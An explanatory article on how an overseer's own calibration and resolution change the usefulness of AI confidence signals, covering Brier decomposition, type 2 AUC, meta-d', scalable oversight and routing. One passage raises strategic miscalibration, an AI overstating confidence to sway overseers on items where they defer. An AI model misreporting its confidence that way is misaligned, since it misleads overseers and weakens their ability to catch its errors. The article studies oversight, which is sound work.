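# How an overseer's own metacognitive skill changes the value of AI confidence signals

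## What an AI's confidence signal is and why the overseer's self-knowledge matters

Many AI systems can report how likely their answers are to be correct. People who check AI output use this reported probability, called a confidence signal, to decide which answers to accept. How much the signal helps them depends partly on their metacognition, which here means their ability to tell when their own judgments are likely to be right.

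A programmer is reviewing code from an AI system. The AI reports 85% confidence that the code handles empty files correctly, but after reading the code, the programmer leans towards thinking that it crashes on them. This example assumes that the 85% is accurate, that she and the AI make mistakes independently, and that both answers were equally likely at the outset. If she is right 60% of the time when she is this sure, Bayes' rule gives the AI's answer a 79% chance of being correct, and she should accept it. If she is right 95% of the time, that chance drops to 23%, and she should reject it. Her best choice changes at 85%, where her reliability equals the AI's.

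The AI's confidence number is the same in both cases, but the overseer's own reliability differs, and she has to estimate it because the screen doesn't show it. If her verdicts are right 60% of the time but she feels 95% sure of them, she will reject the AI's answer when they disagree. She will then be right in only 21% of these disagreements, when accepting the AI's answer would have made her right in 79%.

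The programmer is an overseer, the person (or sometimes another AI) who accepts, rejects or rates an AI's output. Reliance means adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) derive a rule for reliance when wrongly adopting the AI's answer is as bad as wrongly keeping one's own. The switch-point is the level of AI confidence at which the AI is as likely to be right as the person. The person should keep their own answer below the switch-point and take the AI's above it. A reviewer who would much rather delay a release than ship a bug needs a different switch-point, but still has to compare the same two probabilities. The derivation assumes that the person's confidence equals their real chance of being right. Without that assumption the rule is still correct, but the person may be unable to follow it.

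People do seem to make this kind of comparison. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, review experiments in which participants followed an AI more readily when it was confident and they were not. But in an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight. This was almost entirely because they overrated their own information, rather than because they distrusted the AI. In earlier work, Agarwal and colleagues had attributed such underweighting to distrust, so the cause may well vary with the task.

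### Calibration and resolution

Knowing how likely one is to be right involves both calibration and resolution, and someone can be good at one but poor at the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being correct. Resolution is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

Two hypothetical reviewers, Ana and Ben, each judge 200 items and get 140 (70%) right. Ana reports 70% confidence every time. Ben reports 95% confidence on half of the items and gets 95 of those 100 right; on the other half he reports 45% and gets 45 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's confidence has any resolution, because Ana's is the same whether she is right or wrong.

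Suppose Ana and Ben each have an AI that is right 85% of the time on both halves and reports 85% confidence. Ana does best by deferring on everything, which brings her accuracy to 85%. Ben can keep his own answer where he is 95% sure and defer on the rest, which brings his accuracy to 90%. Ben benefits more from the same confidence signal, even though he and Ana are equally skilled at the task.

A third reviewer, Cleo, sorts the items exactly as Ben does and is right just as often, but she says "99%" where he says "95%" and "90%" where he says "45%". Her resolution equals Ben's, but her calibration is poor. If she takes her own numbers at face value, she never defers and stays at 70%, well below Ana. Someone who knew about Cleo's habit could correct her numbers and bring her up to Ben's 90%. No such correction would help Ana, because her confidence doesn't indicate which of her answers are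 right. Li and Steyvers note that engineers can often fix an AI model's calibration afterwards with a simple rescaling, while improving its resolution typically requires changing the model or its training.

An overseer's metacognitive profile consists of their accuracy, calibration and resolution on a given kind of task. It is defined for each kind of task because human metacognition is probably partly general and partly specific to a domain, according to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025). A person who knows the limits of their eyesight may therefore still misjudge their memory. Psychologists have formal measures of calibration and resolution, and both concepts also apply to the AI.

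### Where confidence signals come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks, rescaled so that the options' probabilities add up to one, can serve as its confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for open-ended answers, because averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence mostly measures how fluent the sentence is. Companies also often withhold token probabilities for their most capable models.

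Repeated sampling needs no such access, but the overseer's software must ask the model each question many times. The confidence signal is the share of answers that agree. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) sampled their AI fact-checker 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted samples, and calculated the share that agreed with the majority verdict. They showed this share to some human raters in forms such as "low (65%)".

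It is easier to ask the model for a percentage, or to read the hedges in its prose, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". But someone has to turn the hedges into numbers, and readers disagree about what the words mean. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer conveyed, and the English ranges were on average 23 percentage points wide. Japanese speakers read strongly worded answers as less certain than speakers of the other six languages did. Both hedges and stated percentages may also reflect a learned style of talking more than the model's actual uncertainty, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026).

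Terranova and her co-authors also compared all four signals, on 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges, and stated percentages. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of five, and on questions with four options they were sometimes below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly. In a smaller check on open-ended questions, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities. But confidence still differed from accuracy by about 49 points on average for hedges and 54 for token probabilities, so neither would be much use to an overseer. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant improved the resolution of token probabilities and repeated sampling but damaged their calibration, so in models, as in people, better resolution does not guarantee better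 calibration.

This ranking probably shouldn't carry much weight by itself. Earlier comparisons of token probabilities with stated confidence reached conflicting conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one performs better can depend on how researchers measure them, even when the answers stay the same. In practice, it matters more to an overseer that users see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Unless someone has built a display like the one at DeepMind, the overseer has to rely on the percentages and hedges in that text.

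The quality of an AI's confidence signals depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the confidence percentages that 15 leading models gave on 200 four-option questions. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and always saying "25%". The two best did about as well as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by AI agents. In that audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

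So the programmer might be right to take "85%" literally from one model and discount it heavily from another, but she will struggle to look up how well calibrated each model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Scalable oversight and the two questions

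Comparing one's own judgment with the AI's matters most where the AI knows more than the person checking it. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers supervise AI systems on tasks the overseers cannot fully judge unaided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it more broadly, as techniques that might let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, so the overseer in this literature is sometimes a weaker AI. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest checking a large volume of output.

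Three methods come up repeatedly. In rater assistance, an AI helps a human rater by criticising the output or doing part of the checking. In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Routing, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization, sends each item to whichever rater, human or AI, is more likely to get it right. For example, it can send people the items on which the AI's confidence is low.

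Routing an AI's low-confidence cases to a human overseer can raise accuracy even when the AI is more accurate overall. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while the human raters' majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving people just those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

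In a limiting case of Li and Steyvers' model, the human does no better than chance, so the best policy is to always defer to the AI, and the resolution of the AI's confidence doesn't affect the result. The overseer's self-knowledge makes no difference in that case either. It can matter only where the overseer, though weaker overall, is sometimes right when the AI is wrong. Always deferring is also an odd policy for oversight, which is meant to catch the cases where the AI shouldn't be trusted.

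The DeepMind researchers set one threshold for the whole pool of raters. They also found that the best form of assistance changed between rounds. When they drew on the same pool again, after its members had had more practice, the accuracy of individual unassisted ratings on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, a display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than they were with no help. In the earlier round, it had made no significant difference overall. The raters had become more skilled and may also have become better judges of their own skill, but the comparison can't separate the two.

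This raises the question of whether designers should fit oversight protocols to the metacognitive profiles of the people who run them. Ana, Ben and Cleo would each do best under a different arrangement. Ana could hand her items to the AI, Ben needs the freedom to choose, and Cleo needs someone to correct her numbers before she uses them. Whether the gain is worth the trouble of measuring people depends on how stable and measurable their profiles are.

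Good self-knowledge might make an overseer easier to mislead when the AI's stated confidence may serve some end other than informing the overseer, which is called strategic miscalibration. Ben defers on exactly the items where he is unsure, so he would not resist a model that overstated its confidence on those items. But he holds firm on the items where he is 95% sure, so talking him out of a correct verdict on those would be harder than talking Ana out of one, since she defers on everything.

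Few studies address either question directly, because few combine measures of metacognition with scalable oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists harnessing human metacognition as a topic for research. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers have rarely investigated even well-known human biases in this setting. They also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. The reanalysis found that, on the factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the success may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy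 depends on how well people can judge what they know, so metacognitive skill, which nobody measured, may have contributed to the result. Field evidence is also lacking, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Much of the evidence therefore comes from ordinary experiments on human-AI decisions. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers. Participants fell well short of the best use of that advice, and the size of the shortfall varied with their own calibration and resolution. This finding is close to the relationship at issue, but the setting is very different from oversight. Steyvers and Kumar note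 that such laboratory studies usually involve simulated AIs, low stakes, tasks that require little expertise, and often a single session. Participants in the dot task also saw the evidence for the right answer, whereas an overseer checking work beyond their training may not recognise the evidence when they see it.

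## Calibration, resolution and meta-d': how self-knowledge is measured

Researchers measure an overseer's self-knowledge by recording how confident the overseer was in each answer and whether it was right. A single overall self-rating isn't enough. Suppose a reviewer rates her ability to find bugs at 9 out of 10 and then does badly. She may dislike giving herself low marks, or she may be unable to tell her good verdicts from her bad ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that one rating can't separate these explanations, and that the Kruger and Dunning experiments on how poor performers judge themselves relied on such ratings.

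The record also requires an answer key. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks that often lack one, so an overseer's scores would have to come from similar items with known answers.

### Net confidence and the Brier score

The simplest measure is net confidence:

net confidence = mean stated confidence − share of answers correct

Positive net confidence means overconfidence. Ana and Ben, the two well-calibrated reviewers, both score zero. Cleo, who sorts items as Ben does but inflates her confidence ratings, states 94.5% on average and is right 70% of the time, so she scores +24.5 percentage points. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2023) uses the term "metacognitive bias" for this tendency to report more or less confidence than long-run performance warrants.

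Net confidence misses errors that cancel out. A reviewer who says "90%" on half the items and "50%" on the other half, and gets 70% right on both, has a net confidence of zero even though every number she gives is off by 20 points.

The Brier score avoids this by squaring the error on each item before averaging. Write f for the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

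Brier score = average of (f − o)²

A lower total is better. When Ben says "95%", the item adds 0.0025 to the total if he is right and 0.9025 if he is wrong.

The score came out of weather forecasting, and so did the standard way of taking it apart, which Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence. Group k has nₖ of the N answers, a stated confidence of fₖ, and a share correct of aₖ. The overall share correct is a. Then:

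Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Reliability measures how far the stated numbers lie from the actual hit rates, so despite its name, a high value means poor calibration. Some psychologists also use "reliability" to mean resolution. Resolution measures how far the groups' hit rates differ from the person's overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the person is right.

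Here are the three reviewers' results, with one further measure, the type 2 AUC, in the last column.

| Reviewer | Right answers at each stated confidence | Net confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 140 of 200 at 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 95 of 100 at 95%, 45 of 100 at 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.1475 | 0.80 |
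| Cleo | 95 of 100 at 99%, 45 of 100 at 90% | +0.245 | 0.1021 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.2496 | 0.80 |

The accuracy in each of Ben's two groups differs by 0.25 from his overall accuracy of 0.70, so his resolution is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. Cleo's groups have the same accuracies as Ben's, but her confidence is off by 0.04 in one group and 0.45 in the other. Her calibration error is the average of the squares of those two differences, or 0.1021.

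Cleo's Brier score is worse than Ana's, and about what she would get by saying "50%" every time. Someone who picked overseers by Brier score would therefore choose Ana, even though Cleo's confidence carries a good deal of information and Ana's carries none.

### What a fixed mapping can repair

Recalibrating Cleo's numbers, by replacing "99%" with 95% and "90%" with 45%, would lower her Brier score from 0.2496 to 0.1475, which is Ben's score. The drop from recalibration always equals the reliability term. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives both reliability and resolution as differences between Brier scores. Reliability is the score of the stated numbers minus the score after recalibration. Always stating the overall success rate would give each of the three reviewers a score of 0.21, and resolution is that score minus the score after recalibration.

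Ana's resolution would stay at zero under any fixed mapping, because a mapping can merge groups but can't split them. The weather scientists Zhu and Ebert make the same point about forecasts, that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. Good calibration alone is also a weak achievement. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they needn't carry any information. Ana only has to know her average to be well calibrated.

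Cleo's problem is therefore much easier for the designer of an oversight protocol to fix than Ana's. Learning the mapping still requires a set of scored items, and the mapping stops working if Cleo changes her habits, which she might well do when she sees her numbers corrected.

According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the split also overstates what recalibration could achieve when the sample is limited. For example, if a reviewer gave each of 200 items a different confidence, each confidence level would contain one answer and would be either 100% or 0% correct. Her resolution would look perfect even if she had picked the numbers at random. Using only a few confidence levels and testing the mapping on fresh items both help.

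Resolution in Murphy's sense doesn't depend on which numbers the person uses. Fleming and Lau imagine a subject who is right 60% of the time and rates every right answer at 90% and every wrong one at 80%. Her two ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, so her resolution is 0.24, which equals the uncertainty term and is the maximum possible. Fleming and Lau remark that it could be higher if she spread her ratings out more, but this is incorrect by their own formula.

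That ceiling makes it hard to compare people. Someone who is right 70% of the time can reach a resolution of at most 0.21, and someone who is right 95% of the time at most 0.0475, however well they know themselves.

### The type 2 AUC

Psychologists call judging an item the type 1 task and judging one's own answer the type 2 task. The type 2 AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every correct answer has a higher rating than every error.

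Ben has 140 right answers and 60 errors, which make 8,400 pairs of one right answer and one error. The right answer has the higher confidence in 5,225 pairs (95 × 55), the error does in 225 (45 × 5), and the other 2,950 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so his AUC is (5,225 + 1,475) / 8,400, or about 0.80. All of Ana's pairs are ties, so her AUC is 0.5. Cleo's is the same as Ben's because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings.

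AUC stands for "area under the curve". For each confidence level, the curve plots the share of right answers given at or above that level against the share of errors given at or above it.

The AUC is a good guide to how useful confidence could be. Li and Steyvers found that people working with equally accurate AIs gained more when the AI's AUC was higher. But the AUC does not measure calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who says "100%" for every right answer and "99%" for every error. This person's AUC is perfect, but anyone who took the numbers literally would accept all the errors.

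The AUC also depends on how good the person is at the task itself. Psychologists use signal detection theory to explain this dependence and correct for it.

### Hits, false alarms and d'

Signal detection theory describes how people decide between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a fourth reviewer, Dina, checks 200 code changes, half of which contain a bug. She flags 84 of the 100 buggy changes, a hit rate of 0.84, and 16 of the 100 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 0.16.

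In this theory, each change leaves Dina with some level of suspicion. Her suspicion follows one bell curve for clean changes and another, centered higher, for buggy ones. She flags a change when her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Because the curves overlap, some clean changes look worse to her than some buggy ones, and she makes mistakes wherever she sets the threshold.

The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d' (pronounced "d-prime"). Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the hit and false alarm rates reveal the distance:

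d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.16) is −0.99. Dina's d' is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2. A d' of zero would mean she couldn't tell buggy code from clean code at all.

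Psychologists prefer d' to plain accuracy because accuracy also changes with the threshold for flagging. A more suspicious reviewer might flag 93% of the buggy changes and 31% of the clean ones. Her accuracy is 81%, lower than Dina's 84%, but her d' is also about 2. In the theory's terms, she can tell buggy code from clean code as well as Dina can, but her threshold is lower. The formula c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] gives the threshold's position, which is 0 for Dina and −0.49 for her colleague.

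### From confidence ratings to meta-d'

Dina also marks each verdict as "sure" or "unsure". She is sure of 99 of her 168 right verdicts (59%) and 9 of her 32 wrong ones (28%). The d' formula doesn't suit these two figures, although psychologists have tried treating such figures as a second hit rate and false alarm rate. The formula assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width. The evidence behind right and wrong verdicts doesn't, because Dina's threshold cuts each of the original bell curves in two. Her right verdicts come from the larger pieces and her errors from the remaining tails.

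Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, avoided this problem by returning to the two original curves. Their method starts from an ideal observer whose confidence draws on the same evidence as her verdict. The further her suspicion is from the threshold, in either direction, the more confident she is.

For such an observer, d' and the criterion determine how well confidence can separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) works through a case where d' is 2, the threshold is 0, and the observer says "sure" only when suspicion is more than one standard deviation from the threshold. The curves are then centred at +1 for buggy changes and −1 for clean ones. A buggy change has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a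 50% chance of exceeding 1, so the observer is sure of 50/84, or 59%, of her hits. A clean change has a 15.9% chance of exceeding 0 and a 2.3% chance of exceeding 1, so she is sure of only 14% of her false alarms. By symmetry, the figures are the same for verdicts of "clean".

Dina has the same d' and is also sure of 59% of her correct verdicts, but she is sure of 28% of her errors, twice the ideal share. So her confidence doesn't reflect all the evidence behind her verdicts.

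The method then works backwards to find the d' at which an ideal observer would produce Dina's actual pattern of 59% and 28%. That value, about 1.3, is her meta-d'. Barrett, Dienes and Seth define meta-d' as the d' that would have led to the observed confidence data if the person had used all the information behind their decisions.

Dina's illustrative value can be found by trial and error in a spreadsheet because she uses only two levels of confidence and the example assumes the same pattern for flagged and unflagged code. Real ratings have more levels and rarely match any ideal observer exactly, so they need fitting software. The software searches for the meta-d' and confidence thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable, while holding the person's bias towards one verdict (c divided by d') at its measured value. Maniscalco and Lau provide free code for this, and *HMeta-d* is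 a Bayesian alternative. When Maniscalco and Lau simulated 10 million decisions with a d' of 2, adding noise to the evidence behind the confidence ratings but not the evidence behind the decisions, the fitted meta-d' was 1.07.

### Why M-ratio divides by task skill

The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d'. A value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the decision. Dina's ratio is about 0.65, and the simulated observer's is just over 0.5. The ratio can exceed 1 if the person gains information after deciding, such as by noticing a slip just after pressing the button.

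Meta-d' is divided by d' because task skill alone improves the raw measures. Under the theory's assumptions, an ideal observer with a d' of 1 has a type 2 AUC of about 0.66, and one with a d' of 2 has an AUC of about 0.80. Both use their evidence perfectly, but the second has better evidence. So one overseer may have a higher AUC than another only because she is better at the task or had easier items.

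This effect is large in real data. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on existing datasets. From the hardest to the easiest items, meta-d' and AUC both rose by more than two standard deviations on average. The M-ratio fell by about 0.2, so dividing by d' removes most of the effect but slightly overcorrects.

Whether to remove the effect of skill depends on the purpose. Maniscalco and Lau describe two observers who both have a meta-d' of 1, one with a d' of 1 and the other with a d' of 2. Their confidence separates right from wrong equally well, but their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5. The M-ratio seems to be the wrong measure for deciding whether to trust an overseer's confidence on today's items, because that decision depends on absolute resolution and calibration. It is more useful for deciding what to improve. The second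 observer has evidence that she isn't using when she rates her confidence, so practice at self-assessment might help her. The first observer already uses all of hers and can improve only by getting better at the task.

### Where the M-ratio misleads

If Ben's errors and ratings are spread evenly over buggy and clean code, his 70% accuracy gives a d' of 1.05, and his confidence ratings give a meta-d' of about 2.8. His M-ratio is then about 2.6, far above the supposed ideal of 1.

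Ben's M-ratio is inflated because the theory assumes items of roughly equal difficulty, and his are half easy and half very hard. He can separate most of his right answers from his errors just by noticing which items are hard. That skill is valuable in an overseer, but the M-ratio isn't meant to measure it. Rahnev likewise warns that mixing conditions can strongly affect scores on these measures. Real review queues also mix easy and hard items, so M-ratios computed from them are likely to be inflated too.

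A second problem is that when an overseer does little better than chance, d' is close to zero, and dividing by it produces extreme values. Fleming and Lau suggest taking logarithms or using the difference, meta-d' − d', but Rahnev found that difference measures correct poorly for task performance. This is awkward for scalable oversight, where overseers may be close to chance on the most important tasks.

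General confidence also affects the measures more than their designers hoped. Fleming and Lau recommend the AUC partly because, in theory, a tendency to give high ratings doesn't affect it. But when Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them more confident overall, the AUC rose by half a standard deviation and the M-ratio by about a quarter. Rahnev also found that most of the 17 measures have poor test-retest reliability across days.

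The M-ratio is still useful, but it shouldn't be used alone. It doesn't measure calibration, and Maniscalco and Lau themselves call meta-d' descriptive rather than explanatory. A low value shows that some of the evidence behind a decision is missing from the confidence ratings, but not how it was lost.

### The same measures on AI models

Because meta-d' comes from verdicts and confidence ratings alone, researchers can compute it for anything that gives both, including a language model. In principle, this puts the overseer and the AI on the same scale. Servajean and Servajean applied it to three 2025 models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each task used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences, and the model rated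 its confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5.

The table gives each M-ratio, with the type 2 AUC in brackets.

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.77 (0.67) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.55) |

All three models lost some of the evidence behind their answers when they rated their confidence, though GPT-5 lost little. DeepSeek's skill fell from the first task to the last, with d' dropping from 3.2 to 1.3, but its M-ratio hardly changed. Its AUC also fell, which could be mistaken for a collapse in self-knowledge. AUC and M-ratio can even rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

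Part of the fall in AUC may instead be due to coarse ratings. Outside the first task, the models used less of the rating scale, and Mistral at one point used essentially two of the five levels. Coarse ratings produce ties, which pull the AUC towards 0.5. The low AUCs still matter to an overseer, because ties make the ratings less useful whatever the M-ratio is.

The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people would compare on these tasks. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews comparisons on other tasks. Some commercial models separated their right and wrong answers better than people did, for instance when predicting American football games, but such experiments often had fewer than 50 examples.

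*Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* (Trinh, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used meta-d' to choose between AIs. For each picture, a program chose which of two image classifiers to trust, based on each classifier's confidence in that picture and its meta-d' over the last 100 pictures, updated every 50. After 1,000 pictures, the combination was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the better classifier of each pair. With stronger classifiers, already right about 95% or 98% of the time, the gain was a point or less.

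It's hard to say how much meta-d' contributed. The program was compared with single classifiers, and a program that used only their raw confidence might have gained as much. The program also received the right answer after every picture, which an overseer usually doesn't. The pictures in the main test fell into ten categories, whereas meta-d' is designed for choices between two.

That last restriction matters for oversight. A person who accepts or rejects an AI's output makes a two-way decision, so d' and meta-d' suit them well, but the AI that wrote the output usually wasn't choosing between two options. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that free-form answers provide no separate two-way decision from which to calculate d'. If researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of item, d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of confidence against correctness,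 so their ratio, the M-ratio, is close to 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. An overseer and an AI can therefore be compared on the same scale only if the AI also judges whether outputs are acceptable.

Cacioli made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper, then replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that is removed by knowing the confidence. It is 0 when confidence is uninformative, and it doesn't require a two-way decision. On a set of trivia questions, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 across four small open models. The least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least informative, but on a second set of questions accuracy and informativeness were unrelated.

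These results had to be corrected because the program that graded the answers had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. It failed to recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. With better grading, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the trivia questions rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four to the third most informative. Cacioli warns that some grading error remains. An overseer's metacognitive profile can be distorted in the same way when the answer key is in doubt, because a person who is confident and right will look overconfident on an item whose key is wrong.

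## What an AI's confidence is worth to overseers who know themselves well or badly

Seeing the AI's confidence can only help an overseer if it changes which answers she accepts. To measure the help, compare her accuracy in two situations. In both, she sees the AI's answers and knows how often the AI is right on average. In one of them, she also sees its confidence in each answer. The value of the signal is the difference:

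signal value = final accuracy with the AI's confidence − final accuracy knowing only the AI's average accuracy

This definition is narrower than the usual one for the value of AI advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) compares a person who has the advice with a person who has no AI at all, so it includes the value of the AI's answers as well as its confidence. It defines the marginal value of the advice as the most it could reduce the person's expected losses, given what the person already knows. The person's actual gain is this marginal value minus a penalty for using the advice badly. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI. A confidence signal can have a negative value for the same reason, although someone who used it perfectly could never lose by seeing it.

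### A model of joint accuracy

Li and Steyvers derive a formula for the accuracy an overseer can reach with an AI's help. Their AI is right on a share θ of items. Because its confidence c has to lie between 0 and 1, they work with the log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), which can take any value. The log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ when the AI is right and one with a lower mean, μ₀, when it is wrong, both with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call confidence with this pattern logit-normal.

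The AI's resolution is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

This d has the same form as d', but it compares right answers with wrong ones. The type 2 AUC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of x. A d of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, and a d of 1 gives 0.76.

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer with confidence c is right:

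logit P(right | c) = logit(θ) + (d/σ) × [logit(c) − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2]

An answer whose log-odds lie halfway between the two centres is exactly as reliable as the AI's average answer. Reliability rises with confidence, and it rises faster when d is larger.

Suppose for now that the overseer has the same chance h of being right on every item. At the switch-point c*, the AI's chance of being right is also h, so replacing the left side of the equation with logit(h) and solving for the confidence gives:

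logit(c*) = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + (σ/d) × [logit(h) − logit(θ)]

The last step is to count the right answers on each side of the switch-point. Write r for the switch-point's distance from the centre of the curve for right answers, in standard deviations:

r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2

A share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its errors fall below the switch-point. So:

joint accuracy = θ[1 − Φ(r)] + h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)]

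The first term is the AI's right answers that the overseer accepts. The second is the share of items on which she keeps her own answer, multiplied by her accuracy.

Suppose an overseer is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 66% of the time, with a d of 1. Then r is −0.96, and 17% of the AI's right answers and 51% of its errors fall below her switch-point. She keeps her own answer on 29% of the items and gets 55% of those right, which adds 16 percentage points to their joint accuracy. The AI's right answers that she accepts add another 55, for a total of 71%. If she had known only the AI's average accuracy, she would have accepted all its answers and scored 66%, so the signal raises her accuracy by about 5 points.

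The final formula contains d but not μ₀, μ₁ or σ separately. An AI that reports "99%" whenever a calibrated AI would report "80%" is therefore just as useful, provided the overseer knows how to translate its numbers.

That proviso is one of several strong assumptions. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that they describe an ideal overseer, who is perfectly calibrated, knows how reliable the AI is at each level of confidence, and combines that knowledge optimally with her own judgment. The formula also assumes that she is equally accurate whether the AI is confident or not. That assumption fails if the same items are hard for both.

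An overseer would normally have to learn the AI's reliability from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study the losses that build up during this learning when the decision has two options and the person finds out the right answer every time. In the worst case, these losses grow with the square root of the number of combinations of human and AI confidence. An overseer with three levels of confidence and an AI with ten have 30 combinations. The losses are smaller if the chance of a given outcome, such as a bug, always rises with both the person's confidence in that outcome and the AI's. The overseer then needs to learn only one threshold for the AI's confidence at each level of her own, and the number of AI levels no longer matters. An overseer with finer self-knowledge has more thresholds to learn,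 but this disadvantage disappears if she makes enough decisions.

### Less accurate AIs and overseers at chance

A less accurate AI can be the better assistant if its resolution is high enough, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion scenario. For the overseer who is right 55% of the time, their formula gives a joint accuracy of 71% with an AI that has 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.76, and 77% with an AI that has 55% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99.

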